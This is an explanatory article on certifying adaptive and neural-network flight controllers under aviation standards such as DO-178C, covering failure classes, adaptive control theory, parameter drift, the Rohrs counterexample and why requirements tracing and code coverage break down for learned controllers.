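# Certifying adaptive learned controllers that are hard to interpret

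## How is a flight controller certified, and what makes a learned one different?

A safety-critical controller is a device, now usually software, that controls a machine whose failure could kill someone, such as an airliner or an insulin pump. A regulator has to approve the controller before it goes into service. Engineers normally get that approval through specification-oriented certification, in which they write a complete account of what the controller must do and then show, before it operates, that it does exactly that.

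Learned controllers fit the arrangement badly. They get their behaviour from training on data rather than from an engineer's equations, and some keep changing in service. There is no complete description beforehand of what they will do, and engineers often cannot interpret their internal values. Whether anyone can certify such a controller, and on what evidence, matters in medicine, road transport and industry as well as aviation. Civil aviation is a good place to begin because its rules define the steps from an aircraft's function down to a line of code.

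### Feedback, gains and margins

Cruise control in a car is a feedback loop. The driver sets 100 km/h, a sensor measures the actual speed, and the cruise control opens or closes the throttle to shrink the difference. When the car slows on a climb, the difference grows and the cruise control opens the throttle further, even though nobody programmed it specifically for hills.

Control engineers call the thing being controlled the plant, which here is the car. The error is the difference between the desired and measured speed. A gain is a number that sets how strongly the controller reacts to the error, for example 2 per cent more throttle for every km/h of error. A flight controller has the same parts, but the plant is the aircraft, and the controller moves the elevators, ailerons and rudder instead of the throttle.

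Choosing the gain is difficult because a car responds with a delay. If the gain is too high, the car is still accelerating as it passes 100, the throttle closes too late, and the speed swings back and forth. The loop is stable if these swings die away and unstable if they grow. An engineer can prove stability only for a mathematical model, and no real aircraft exactly matches its model. *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, by the computer scientist Rushby, mentions differences in rivets, dents, paint, surface dirt and weight distribution.

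The engineer works out how wrong the aircraft model could be before the control loop becomes unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's overall gain could rise before oscillations stop dying away. The phase margin is how much extra delay the loop could tolerate before the same thing happens, expressed as a fraction of a cycle. If each cycle of the oscillation at that limit takes one second, a phase margin of 45 degrees (an eighth of a cycle) means the loop can tolerate an extra eighth of a second of delay.

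Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) point out in *Verification of Adaptive Systems* that the US airworthiness rules do not mention these margins. The rules require behaviour that can be observed in flight. For example, most of an aircraft's quick oscillations after a disturbance must be "heavily damped", which typically means that they almost vanish within one cycle.

### From aircraft function to assurance level

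Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a controller that holds an airliner's pitch, the angle of its nose above or below the horizon. Before turning to the software, the manufacturer carries out a functional hazard assessment, which lists the aircraft's functions and works out what would happen if each one were lost or went wrong. Rushby (2011) observes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that wrong action is often worse than no action. If a pitch controller disconnects, the pilot can still fly the aircraft, but if it pushes the nose down just after take-off, the pilot may have no time to respond.

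Every failure then goes into one of five classes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives a tolerable frequency for each class in its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The class also determines the assurance level, a grade from A to E that sets how much evidence the software needs.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Tolerable average rate per flight hour | Assurance level |
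|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
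| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement | E |

The FAA traces the figure of one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority estimated about one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those to aircraft systems, which gives one in ten million. Analysing every hazard to show that the total stayed below that limit was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each. The FAA still uses the number because aircraft designed with its help have proved acceptably safe. Meeting it is not enough, because no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ counts for little if experience shows that the failure does happen.

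For parts that wear out, engineers can reach such numbers by multiplication. If a part fails once in a million hours, and its backup has an undetected failure a thousandth of the time, the pair fails at a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Software faults come from mistakes in requirements, design or code rather than wear. Every copy contains the same mistakes, so a backup running the same program will fail along with the original.

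Engineers used to catch such mistakes by testing a system exhaustively. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for a complex system, because nobody can list all the states it might enter, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Engineers instead use development assurance, which is planned, documented work to find and correct errors. This work must be more rigorous when the consequences of a failure would be worse. Our pitch controller can cause a catastrophe, so it needs level A, the most rigorous level.

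Two industry documents guide the work up to this point. ARP4761 describes safety assessment methods, including the fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to a given disaster. ARP4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. Engineers following it break functions down into requirements, check that the requirements are correct and complete, assign the assurance levels, and pass the result to the software team.

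### What DO-178C asks for

The software team then works to DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* recognizes the standard as an acceptable route to approval, as does Europe's regulator. It sets objectives and leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer. Rushby counts 66 objectives at level A in the previous edition, DO-178B, with 65 at level B, 57 at C and 28 at D. People independent of the developers must meet some of them. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), which reconstructs the argument implicit in the standard, describes the 2011 edition as an update of that text rather than a rewrite.

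Every stage of certification involves traceability. Suppose the aircraft needs protection against diving near the ground. A system requirement limits nose-down commands below a certain height, a software requirement gives the exact limit, lines of code apply it, and a test checks it. Documents link each item to the next in both directions, so an engineer can follow the links down to check that the team has implemented and tested every requirement, and up to check that all the code serves a requirement.

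The team must write its tests from the requirements, not from the code. It then measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. Level A requires a strict form called modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For example, a line of code might open the spoilers if the aircraft is on the ground and either the throttles are idle or reverse thrust is on. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough to meet the criterion.

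Rushby sees this rule as a check on the requirements and the code, as well as a way to make testing thorough. Tests written from the requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. A branch that the tests never reach may be code that no requirement called for, and it could do something unintended.

It is not obvious how this evidence of correctness produces a low failure rate. By Rushby's count, Levels A and B differ by only one objective and some extra independence, yet their tolerable failure rates differ by a factor of a hundred. Rushby points to an explanation that other researchers had worked out a decade earlier. On their account, the evidence supports the claim that critical software probably contains no faults, rather than the claim that it fails rarely. More evidence raises that probability, and faultless software does not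 fail however long it runs. This reasoning requires a specification, because "faultless" has no definite meaning without one.

As Holloway and Graydon stress, DO-178C relies on a separate safety process and on the system requirements given to the software team. Software that perfectly meets dangerous requirements is still dangerous.

### Gain scheduling, the adaptation that regulators accept

An aircraft responds to its controls differently when it is low, slow and heavy than when it is high, fast and light, so gains that suit one condition are wrong for the other. The usual solution is gain scheduling, which the NASA engineer Jacklin (2008) describes in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*. Engineers design an ordinary controller, work out good gains for various flight conditions, and store each set in a table. In flight, the computer reads airspeed, altitude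 and the aircraft's configuration, and picks the matching set.

Such a controller can be certified because, at any one flight condition, it is an ordinary fixed controller. Engineers can calculate its margins, simulate it and fly it at the condition it was made for, then move on to the next set. This is a lot of work. Rushby says that an aircraft often has as many as 30 schedules, each needing certification, and the software also has to move smoothly between them. But the work is finite, and everything the controller can do is in the table before the aircraft carries passengers.

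Opinions differ on whether gain scheduling counts as adaptation. Jacklin calls it partial adaptive control. Wilkinson and colleagues exclude it because the computer only looks up values that engineers set in advance and never corrects them based on how well the aircraft is responding. This limitation matters when, for example, ice on a wing changes how the aircraft handles but not the airspeed reading, because the schedule would keep supplying the gains for a clean wing.

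Damage is harder to handle, because a table would need an entry for every way in which a wing, a control surface or an engine might break, and Jacklin argues that there are infinitely many. This is a main reason for wanting a controller that works out new gains for itself. Rushby is not convinced by it, and finds adaptive control more attractive as a way to trim an aircraft efficiently and reduce the number of schedules. He says a better aeroplane would have been the better remedy in both of the accidents that supporters of adaptive control often cite, a DC-10 at Sioux City that lost its hydraulics and a Boeing 737 near Pittsburgh whose rudder swung hard over.

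### Learned, learning and adaptive controllers

"Adaptive controller" is the broadest term in this field. It covers any controller that changes its behaviour in service in response to what it measures, either by changing its parameters (the numbers, such as gains, that determine its output) or by using memory. A gain-scheduled autopilot is adaptive by this definition.

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, and its parameters stay fixed in service. A learning controller keeps adjusting its parameters in service, to values that nobody chose beforehand. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned and learning systems in the same way. A developer can assess each version of a learned system before releasing it. This is impossible for a learning system, so the safety evidence has to cover the learning itself, which the FAA regards as a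 research topic.

Most learned controllers are neural networks. A network consists of many neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The weights are the network's parameters, and they are hard to interpret. A weight of −0.41 between two neurons in the middle of a network has no purpose or physical units. By contrast, a gain of two degrees of elevator per degree of pitch error has both, and an engineer can say what would happen if it doubled.

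Learned and learning controllers therefore raise two difficulties, and a controller can have either one without the other. Its parameters may change in service, so the controller in use is no longer the one that was tested. Its parameters may also be opaque, so nobody can link them to a requirement.

| | Readable parameters | Opaque parameters |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed in service** | A classical autopilot, with or without gain scheduling | A trained neural network with frozen weights |
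| **Changing in service** | An adaptive law that adjusts a few physical gains | A neural network that learns in flight |

The standards grew up around the fixed and readable cell, and the pitch controller belongs there.

A fuel gauge illustrates how certification changes when the parameters are fixed but opaque. It measures rather than controls, but the certification problem is the same. Wilkinson and colleagues recount how the companies Goodrich and Barron Associates used a small neural network to replace the large look-up table that turns sensor signals into a fuel level. The companies trained the network on data from a detailed simulation of the fuel system, froze it, and checked it against data it had not seen in training. They also showed mathematically that its output could not jump wildly between the test points. This gave them much of the usual evidence, but they could not trace the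 requirements into the weights, because a network's structure need not resemble the thing it represents. They could only show that the whole network behaved as specified. The FAA likewise says that designers of neural networks in general cannot derive the weights from a higher requirement or justify them by one.

A controller's parameters can change and still be easy to interpret. Rushby sketches an adaptive flight controller that uses recursive least squares, which updates a best-fit estimate with each new measurement. In such designs, the estimates can be physical quantities, such as how strongly the elevator turns the nose, and the controller computes its gains from them. An engineer can compare such an estimate with the wind-tunnel value and limit how far it may move. Adaptation can still be dangerous. The adapting part and the ordinary controller share one job and can interfere with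 each other, and Rushby blames adaptive control for an X-15 rocket plane crash that killed the pilot.

If a neural network that learns in flight replaces the least-squares estimator, the controller is both changing and hard to interpret. Freezing the weights would stop the change but leave them just as hard to interpret. Restricting the learning to a few physical gains would make the parameters interpretable, but they would still change after the last certification test. This restriction would also give up the network's main advantage, the ability to represent relationships that nobody knows how to write as equations.

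## How does a controller learn in operation, and what does its internal model contain?

A controller that learns in flight has two feedback loops, one around the other. The inner loop is ordinary feedback, in which the controller measures an error and moves the elevator. The outer loop measures how well the inner loop is working and changes its gains. An early method for the outer loop, the MIT rule of 1958, changes a gain in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, recount that this rule could make a loop unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement. Designers then began writing the stability proof first and choosing the adjustment rule that made the proof work.

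### Where the learning happens

In direct adaptation, the outer loop changes the control gains themselves. The usual version runs a reference model, a small simulation of how the aircraft should respond, alongside the real aircraft and adjusts the gains based on the difference between the two responses. Such a controller contains no model of how the aircraft actually behaves, and whatever it has learned about the aircraft is stored in the gains.

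In indirect adaptation, the kind in Rushby's least-squares design, the controller first estimates properties of the plant and then computes its gains as if the estimates were exact. The estimates form an explicit internal model. Wilkinson and colleagues think this matters for safety because engineers can often give an estimated plant property a safe range and a fallback value, although a sudden jump to the fallback could itself upset the aircraft. With direct adaptation, the gains may have no sensible range or fallback value.

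A third design keeps a conventional controller as the primary one and adds a correction from a neural network. *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) shows a version in which the network's inputs are products of flight quantities such as airspeed and angle of attack. The correction is a weighted sum of these inputs, and the outer loop adjusts the weights. A hidden layer between the inputs and the sum is optional.

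When the network has hidden layers, designers usually freeze them and adjust only the last layer. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that this makes the output proportional to each adjustable weight, just as a control signal is proportional to its gain, so the standard stability proof still works. If the hidden layers adapt too, convergence is very hard to prove, and few designs have such a proof. The internal model of a typical neural adaptive controller is therefore a list of weights on functions that the designers fixed beforehand.

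### A worked example with one gain

The smallest useful example has one state and one gain. Let x be how far the plant is from where it should be, and let x′ be the rate at which x changes. The plant is

x′ = ax + u

where u is the control signal and a is a constant that the engineer does not know. If a is positive, the plant is unstable, and any deviation grows until the controller acts. The reference model is

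xₘ′ = −aₘxₘ + r

where r is the command and aₘ sets how quickly the response should settle. The controller applies u = −kx + r, which turns the plant into x′ = (a − k)x + r. This matches the reference model exactly when k equals a + aₘ. Call that ideal value k*. Since nobody knows a, nobody knows k* either, and the controller has to adjust k from the error e = x − xₘ. The learning rule is

k′ = g e x

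where the adaptation gain g sets the speed of learning. The rule makes intuitive sense. If x is positive and above the reference, the feedback is too weak, and the product of e and x is positive, so k rises.

For the proof, subtract the reference model from the plant, which gives e′ = −aₘe − (k − k*)x. Then define a Lyapunov function, a quantity that cannot increase as the system runs:

V = e²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g)

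Its rate of change is

V′ = e e′ + (k − k*)k′/g = −aₘe² − (k − k*)ex + (k − k*)ex = −aₘe²

The designer chose this learning rule because it makes the two terms containing k − k* cancel. V never increases, so e and k stay bounded. V also cannot fall below zero, so the total of aₘe² over all time is finite, and e therefore goes to zero if the command is bounded.

This proof depends on several assumptions:

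- The plant really has the form x′ = ax + u, with no extra lag or delay, and a stays constant.
- Some fixed k* exists that would make the plant match the reference model.
- The engineer knows which way the control pushes. With the sign reversed, the same rule would drive k the wrong way.
- The sensor measures x exactly, and no gust or other disturbance acts on the plant.
- The actuator can deliver any u. If it could deliver at most 1 unit and a were 1, no learning rule could bring the plant back from an x above 1.

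Larger plants need more. When the controller cannot measure every state, the classical proofs also require the engineer to know roughly how many lags the plant has.

The proof does not guarantee that k approaches k*, because V′ contains no term in k − k*. It also gives no stability margin. An engineer approving the controller would want both. Nguyen criticizes Lyapunov theory in general for the lack of a margin, since it can show that an adaptive system is stable but not how close it is to instability.

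### Good control with the wrong gain

In a numerical example with time in seconds, a = 1 and aₘ = 2, so k* = 3. The command is zero and the reference model starts at zero, so the model stays there and e equals x. Initially k = 0, so there is no feedback.

The equations reduce to x′ = (1 − k)x and k′ = gx². Differentiating shows that (k − 1)² + gx² is constant, so k and x move along an ellipse, and their starting values determine where they end. When x reaches zero, k equals 1 plus the square root of that constant. The deviation x peaks as k passes 1, when feedback first outweighs the plant's own instability.

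| Adaptation gain g | Starting x | Peak x | Final k | Delay the loop tolerates at the final k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 | 0.52 s |
| 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 3.24 | 0.41 s |
| 10 | 1 | 1.05 | 4.32 | 0.32 s |

The controller drives x to zero in every run, but k never settles at k* = 3. The first two runs had the same plant and learning rule, yet the gain ended at 2.41 in one and 3.24 in the other, because the initial upset was larger. The value of k that an engineer would see after landing therefore reflects past disturbances as much as the properties of the aircraft.

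The third run shows the price of fast learning. With g = 10, the controller catches the deviation after about 0.09 seconds instead of 0.62, and x barely rises above its starting value. But k overshoots to 4.32, and a high gain leaves less room for delay. To find the limit, freeze k and suppose that the feedback arrives τ seconds late. At the edge of stability the loop oscillates steadily at some frequency ω, which requires k cos ωτ = a and k sin ωτ = ω. Solving these gives

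τ = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

This is 0.52 seconds at the first run's final gain and 0.32 seconds at the third's. Nguyen plots the same trade-off for adaptive flight control, where the tolerable delay shrinks as the adaptation gain rises. Jacklin adds that high adaptation gains often make the tracking error oscillate rapidly, especially when the sensors are noisy, and that engineers can usually find the compromise only in detailed simulation.

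An engineer could not foresee this from the proof. By the proof, a large g even looks better, because the error can never exceed √(e² + (k − k*)²/g), with e and k at their starting values. That bound falls from 3.16 in the first run to 1.38 in the third. Both figures are well above the true peaks, which fits Nguyen's remark that predictions from Lyapunov theory can be too cautious to be practical.

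### Persistent excitation

The gain stopped short of k* because the controller learns only from deviations, and good control removes them. In the first run k′ equals x², so k stopped changing once the deviation was gone, and the integral of x² over the whole run equals the total change in k, 2.41.

Persistent excitation is the condition under which this does not happen. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) gives the standard definition. Let Φ be the list of signals that multiply the unknown parameters. Then Φ is persistently exciting if there is some window length T and some positive number α such that, from every starting time t onward,

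∫ Φ(τ)Φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ αI

with the integral running from t to t + T and I the identity matrix. In plain terms, the signals must vary enough, in every direction and in every window, for as long as the system runs. If they do, the parameter errors go to zero.

With only one gain to learn, Φ is x and the condition is easy to meet. A constant command of r = 2 is enough, because the reference model settles at 1 and the plant can hold that value only if k = 3. The condition is harder to meet with two gains. Suppose the controller must also learn how strongly to pass on the command, so that u = −kx + lr. Under the same constant command, the correct pair, k = 3 and l = 1, holds x at 1, but so does k = 5 with l = 2. The error is zero for both pairs, so the data cannot distinguish them. A command that keeps changing would distinguish them, because the plant responds faster with the second pair.

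An airliner in cruise is close to the constant case. The crew could deliberately shake the aircraft, and Jacklin notes that such a signal improves identification but disturbs steady flight. Without it, an indirect controller hardly moves the controls near the best setting, so its estimator may relate tiny control movements to sensor noise. Control theorists have known about this conflict since around 1960, when Feldbaum argued that a controller must probe an uncertain plant and be cautious with it at the same time.

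Annaswamy and Fradkov regard the gap between control and learning as a strength, since the aircraft behaves acceptably before the learning has finished, even if it never finishes. This is right for control, but it also means that months of accurate tracking are weak evidence that the internal model is correct.

### Drift, bursting and the Rohrs counterexample

A wrong gain would be tolerable if it stayed fixed, but a small constant disturbance can keep it changing. If a disturbance d, such as a steady push from a badly trimmed surface, acts on the plant while the command is zero, the deviation x settles near d/(k − 1) instead of zero. Because x stays nonzero, k′ = gx² stays positive and k rises forever, a problem called parameter drift.

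Suppose the first run ends with k at 2.41 and d is 0.1. Then (k − 1)³ grows by about 3gd², or 0.03, every second. Suppose also that the real loop contains a 0.2-second delay that the engineer left out of the model. The delay is harmless at k = 2.41 but destabilizes the loop once k passes 7.2, which takes a little over two hours. During that time the recorded deviation shrinks from 0.07 to 0.016, so the controller appears to improve until it starts to oscillate. The oscillation then increases x², which makes k grow even faster.

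The speed of drift depends on the square of the disturbance. With d at 0.01, the same failure would take nine days of continuous operation, far longer than an airliner's test flight.

Bursting is a related failure that comes and goes. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain it with a controller that works in discrete steps and tries to hold an output at 1. In the closed loop, each new output equals p times the last output plus q, where p and q depend on the learned gains. The pair p = 0.5, q = 0.5 holds the output at 1, and so does p = −0.9, q = 1.9. Without excitation to distinguish such pairs, small disturbances can shift the gains so that p and q drift along the line p + q = 1 while the output still looks perfect. Once p falls below −1, every deviation flips sign and grows at each step, and the output swings violently. The swings provide enough information to correct the gains, the output settles,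 and the drift begins again. An operator would see an occasional fault with no apparent cause.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, used such problems to attack the whole field. They took a controller designed and proved stable for a plant with a single lag, and simulated it on a plant with two extra lags, each about fifteen times faster than the main one. Fast behaviour that the design leaves out is called unmodelled dynamics, and every real aircraft has some in its actuators, sensors and flexing structure. The extra lags would have barely affected an ordinary fixed controller. The simulations started with a feedback gain of 0.65, far below the limit of about 17 that a standard stability test gives for this plant.

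The adaptive controller failed in two ways. In the first, the command contained a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second (about two and a half cycles per second), where the extra lags delay the response by half a cycle and corrections therefore push in the wrong direction. Adaptation kept raising the loop's gain at that frequency until the loop became unstable. A slightly larger wave at 8 radians per second did not destabilize the loop, because the delay there was less than half a cycle.

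The second failure was drift, which any persistent error could cause, regardless of frequency. Even a very small constant disturbance was enough, with the command at zero. This is more worrying in practice because a designer can keep certain frequencies out of the commands but cannot choose the disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that nobody could confidently use any of the algorithms they had studied.

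That verdict was too broad in one respect, because the evidence covered only the unmodified algorithms of the day. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) lists the Rohrs counterexample, bursting and the MIT rule as failures that now have explanations and remedies. But the counterexample showed that a Lyapunov stability proof for an idealised plant does not carry over to a real one merely because the two are close. The proof was correct and the added lags were small, yet the system still went unstable.

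### The repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is a dead zone, which switches learning off while the error is small. In the drift example, the disturbance leaves a deviation of 0.07, so a dead zone of 0.1 would hold k at 2.41. A larger disturbance would raise k only until the deviation fell back to 0.1, and k could reach the dangerous value of 7.2 only if d exceeded about 0.62. However, the controller never learns from errors below 0.1, and the engineer has to know the likely size of disturbances in advance.

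Another repair adds a leak, which pulls k back towards a starting value. This prevents endless drift, but the pull continues even when k is right. If k leaks towards zero at 1 per cent a second in the worked example with g = 1, the feedback slowly weakens until the plant is unstable again, x grows, and learning resumes. The plant ends up at a deviation of 0.1 instead of zero, even with no disturbance.

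Projection sets hard limits on each parameter. If k may not exceed 5, the loop always tolerates at least 0.28 seconds of delay once it has settled, so the 0.2-second delay can no longer cause the failure described above. Limits also make it easier to prove things about every gain the controller could reach. However, they have to come from prior knowledge of the plant, and that knowledge fails when the aircraft is damaged. If damage raised a from 1 to 4, the ideal gain would be 6, and a controller capped at 5 would be stable but sluggish. If a rose to 6, the capped controller could not stabilize the aircraft. Nguyen likewise writes that bounds make the system more robust but worse at following commands, and that large changes in the aircraft can still make it fail.

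L1 adaptive control instead lets the estimates change very quickly but passes the control signal through a low-pass filter, which removes fast variation before it reaches the actuators. This is meant to separate the speed of learning from robustness. *Adaptive and Efficient Model Predictive Control for Booster Reentry* (2021) explains that adaptation can then be as fast as the processor allows, while the filter protects the stability margins. The designer still has to compromise when choosing the filter. *Improved Robust Adaptive Control of High-order Nonlinear Systems with Guaranteed Performance* (2018) points out that letting more of the signal through reduces the robustness margin, and that the designer must then specify a slower response to restore it.

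Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, have a more basic objection, and the worked example is enough to show it. With the command at zero and a filter of cutoff c, the control signal obeys u′ = −c(u + kx). The plant equation says that u + k*x equals x′ + aₘx. Substituting gives

u′ = −c(x′ + aₘx) − c(k − k*)x

The first part is an ordinary PI controller with no unknown quantities. It responds to the present error plus the accumulated past error, and its gains are fixed, so the designer could have set them before operation. Only the second part involves learning, and Ortega and Panteley prove that (k − k*)x converges to zero whenever the signals stay bounded. They also prove that if the PI controller alone cannot stabilise the plant, neither can the L1 controller. In the example, c must therefore be greater than 1, however fast the controller learns.

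Their proof covers only linear plants whose states the controller can measure, so it does not apply to every L1 design. For those plants, it is hard to refute. They do not deny that L1 controllers have worked in practice, but they attribute that success to the robustness of PI control. If they are right, the L1 controller is the easiest adaptive controller to approve, because a fixed controller could replace it.

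The repairs are less complete for neural networks. Annaswamy and Fradkov consider a network that engineers trained thoroughly for one plant and then left to adapt after the plant changed unexpectedly. They expect such a system to be highly prone to bursting, across thousands of weights instead of two, and in 2021 they called its analysis an open problem.

### Frozen weights with a memory

A recurrent neural network can adapt without changing its weights. It keeps a set of internal numbers, its hidden state, and uses the same weights at every time step to update them from the latest measurements and their previous values. The hidden state is a memory that can hold information about the plant.

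Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, built such a controller for quadrotors, small aircraft with four propellers. They sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors with different masses, sizes, motors and thrust, and trained a separate controller for each by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. They then trained a single recurrent network to imitate all 1,000 controllers. The network's inputs did not identify the quadrotor, so to choose the right motor commands it had to infer the aircraft's characteristics from how the aircraft responded. The network has 2,084 weights and a hidden state of 16 numbers.

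The same frozen network flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. On one of them, a Crazyflie, it followed a fast figure of eight with an average error of 0.19 metres, against 0.17 for a controller trained only for that model. When the researchers rested a tool on top of a hovering quadrotor, the network adjusted to the extra weight and brought the quadrotor back to its original height. It also handled propellers of different shapes on the same aircraft, a condition absent from training.

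Eschmann and colleagues tested whether the network's memory contained a model of the plant, although the network had not been explicitly trained to estimate anything. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the 16 hidden numbers, to predict each simulated quadrotor's thrust-to-weight ratio. On held-out data, the probe accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation, with a typical error of roughly 0.2 in a ratio that went up to 5 in training. The estimate quickly reached the right range and improved as the flight went on.

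This is good evidence that the network contains the information, but weaker evidence about how the controller works, because a probe can detect information that the network does not use. By contrast, k in the worked example has a known role in the control law even when its value is wrong. The probe also covered only one property, on simulated aircraft from the range used in training.

RAPTOR has problems similar to those of older adaptive controllers. Some of the real quadrotors bobbed slowly up and down. Eschmann and colleagues suspect delays in the velocity signal, and adding a delay of 10 to 30 milliseconds reproduced the bobbing in simulation. They think the network relies too heavily on changes in velocity to identify the aircraft, so a late signal would distort its estimate of the aircraft as well as its response. If so, the cause was a lag that the designers had left out, as in the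 Rohrs simulations. The training range matters too. On a simulated quadrotor with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12, the network kept control but made large errors in height, which disappeared when the researchers limited the ratio to 5. The support for RAPTOR consists of simulations and flights, whereas the scalar controller has a stability proof with stated assumptions.

Under the definitions used for certification, RAPTOR is a learned controller because its weights never change in service. But it also adapts, which makes the line between learned and learning controllers hard to draw. In the worked example, g and aₘ are fixed and only k changes. An engineer could call k a parameter, which makes the controller a learning one, or a memory, which makes the same equations a fixed program with one stored number. One real difference is that an engineer chose the update rule for k to make a proof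 work, while RAPTOR's update rule came from training. Another is that RAPTOR's memory resets at each startup, so earlier flights cannot affect the next one, whereas a learning controller may keep its gains for years. Within a flight, though, a record of RAPTOR's weights shows little about what it has learned, because the weights are the same for the 32-gram quadrotor and the 2.4-kilogram one, even while the two receive different motor commands for the same position error.

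## Why does certification against a specification break down when the controller learns?

Specification-oriented certification assumes, as Wilkinson and colleagues describe it, that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. A controller that learns can violate this assumption. In the worked example, the controller settled on a gain that nobody chose, and nobody could have written down the contents of RAPTOR's memory before a flight.

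*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that requirements are complete under DO-178C when they account for everything in the finished software and the developer has evidence for each of them. Code that serves no requirement counts against the developer even if it works correctly. Opaque parameters and changing parameters each make this standard hard to meet.

### Weights that no requirement explains

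In the earlier example, an aircraft needs protection against diving near the ground. Instead of deriving an exact limit from that general requirement, the developer could train a network on thousands of simulated low-level flights and penalise every dive. The network may well prevent dives, but the developer would have no detailed requirement. The FAA says that in such cases the links between levels of requirements "are broken", and the learned algorithm takes the place of the lower-level requirements.

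*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) considers what happens if a developer accepts this and declares the trained network to be the low-level requirements. A network consists of simple arithmetic, so programmers can write code that carries it out exactly and trace the code to the network. This closes the gap between the code and the low-level requirements but leaves one between the network and the higher-level requirement about diving. Reviewers are supposed to check that low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable, and nobody can do that by reading thousands of weights.

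Treating a large network's weights as data does not appear to solve the problem either. DO-178C allows parameter data items, which are files such as configuration tables that change what the software does without changing its code. Weights could be stored in such a file, but the developer must verify all the behaviour that results from its contents. An engineer can do this for a small table by working through its entries. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network, because people cannot work out what its weights mean.

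They do find one route that works. At assurance level D, the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply, and a network that developers train on examples and then freeze can meet all the objectives that do apply. This helps with systems whose failure would be a nuisance to the crew, but not with the pitch controller, which needs level A.

Broken links also hamper the safety analysis. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part could fail and trace the consequences upward. The FAA warns that engineers may be unable to identify a learned system's anomalous behaviour at all. It is hard to predict the effects of a wrong weight because nobody knows what each weight does.

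### One test can cover a whole network

Structural coverage works for ordinary software because different behaviour usually means a different path through the code. In a neural network, nearly all the behaviour depends on the learned weights rather than the path taken through the code.

In many networks, each neuron outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. A programmer can write this as a single decision inside a loop that runs once for every neuron. One input that makes some sums positive and others negative will therefore exercise every line and both outcomes of the decision. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input covered 100 per cent of a network's code. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace,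 makes the same point.

An input that covers all the code would very probably still do so if the trained weights were replaced with random numbers, although the controller would then be useless. The developer can therefore meet the coverage objective and still have almost no evidence of what the network has learned or whether it contains unintended behaviour.

### Parameters that change in service

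So far the weights have been fixed. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that if the weights keep changing, the controller has infinitely many possible parameter values, even when the designer confines each parameter to a narrow range. No set of tests or reviews can cover them all. Sampling does not help much, because ten parameters with only five test values each give almost ten million combinations, even at a single airspeed and aircraft weight.

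A test also needs an expected result to compare with the actual one. If a fixed controller applies two degrees of elevator per degree of pitch error, an error of three degrees should produce six degrees of elevator. With a learned gain, the expected result depends on what has happened to the aircraft before. In the worked example, a deviation of 1 produces a command of −2.41 after one run and −3.24 after another, and the software is working correctly both times. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that engineers can predict an adaptive controller's performance only if they know its learning history.

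They also call the learned state unobservable, which seems too strong. On a test bench, an engineer can load any gains into the computer and calculate the expected output. They note themselves that the controller they studied is deterministic once its starting conditions, including the learned values, are fully defined. The harder problem is deciding which values to load, because nobody knows which ones the controller will reach in service. The calculated command also has to be safe.

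Learning also makes it unclear what the regulator has approved. A controller that updates its gains 50 times a second can go through 180,000 sets of gains in an hour. Two airliners could leave the factory with identical software and have different gains a month later because they flew through different weather. Both would still be running the approved code, but no longer with the parameters that the engineers tested.

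Learning can affect the computer as well as the aircraft. Some networks add neurons while they run, and too many could prevent the computer from finishing its calculations in time. Wilkinson and colleagues expect that even if the network doesn't grow, its learned state will make worst-case memory use and processing time harder to establish.

Learning also weakens a standard defence against software faults, in which two teams write different programs for the same job and the system compares the results. Jacklin notes that two adaptive controllers might steer the aircraft to the same final state along different paths. A disagreement along the way would not necessarily mean that either had failed.

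### Which parts of DO-178 become harder

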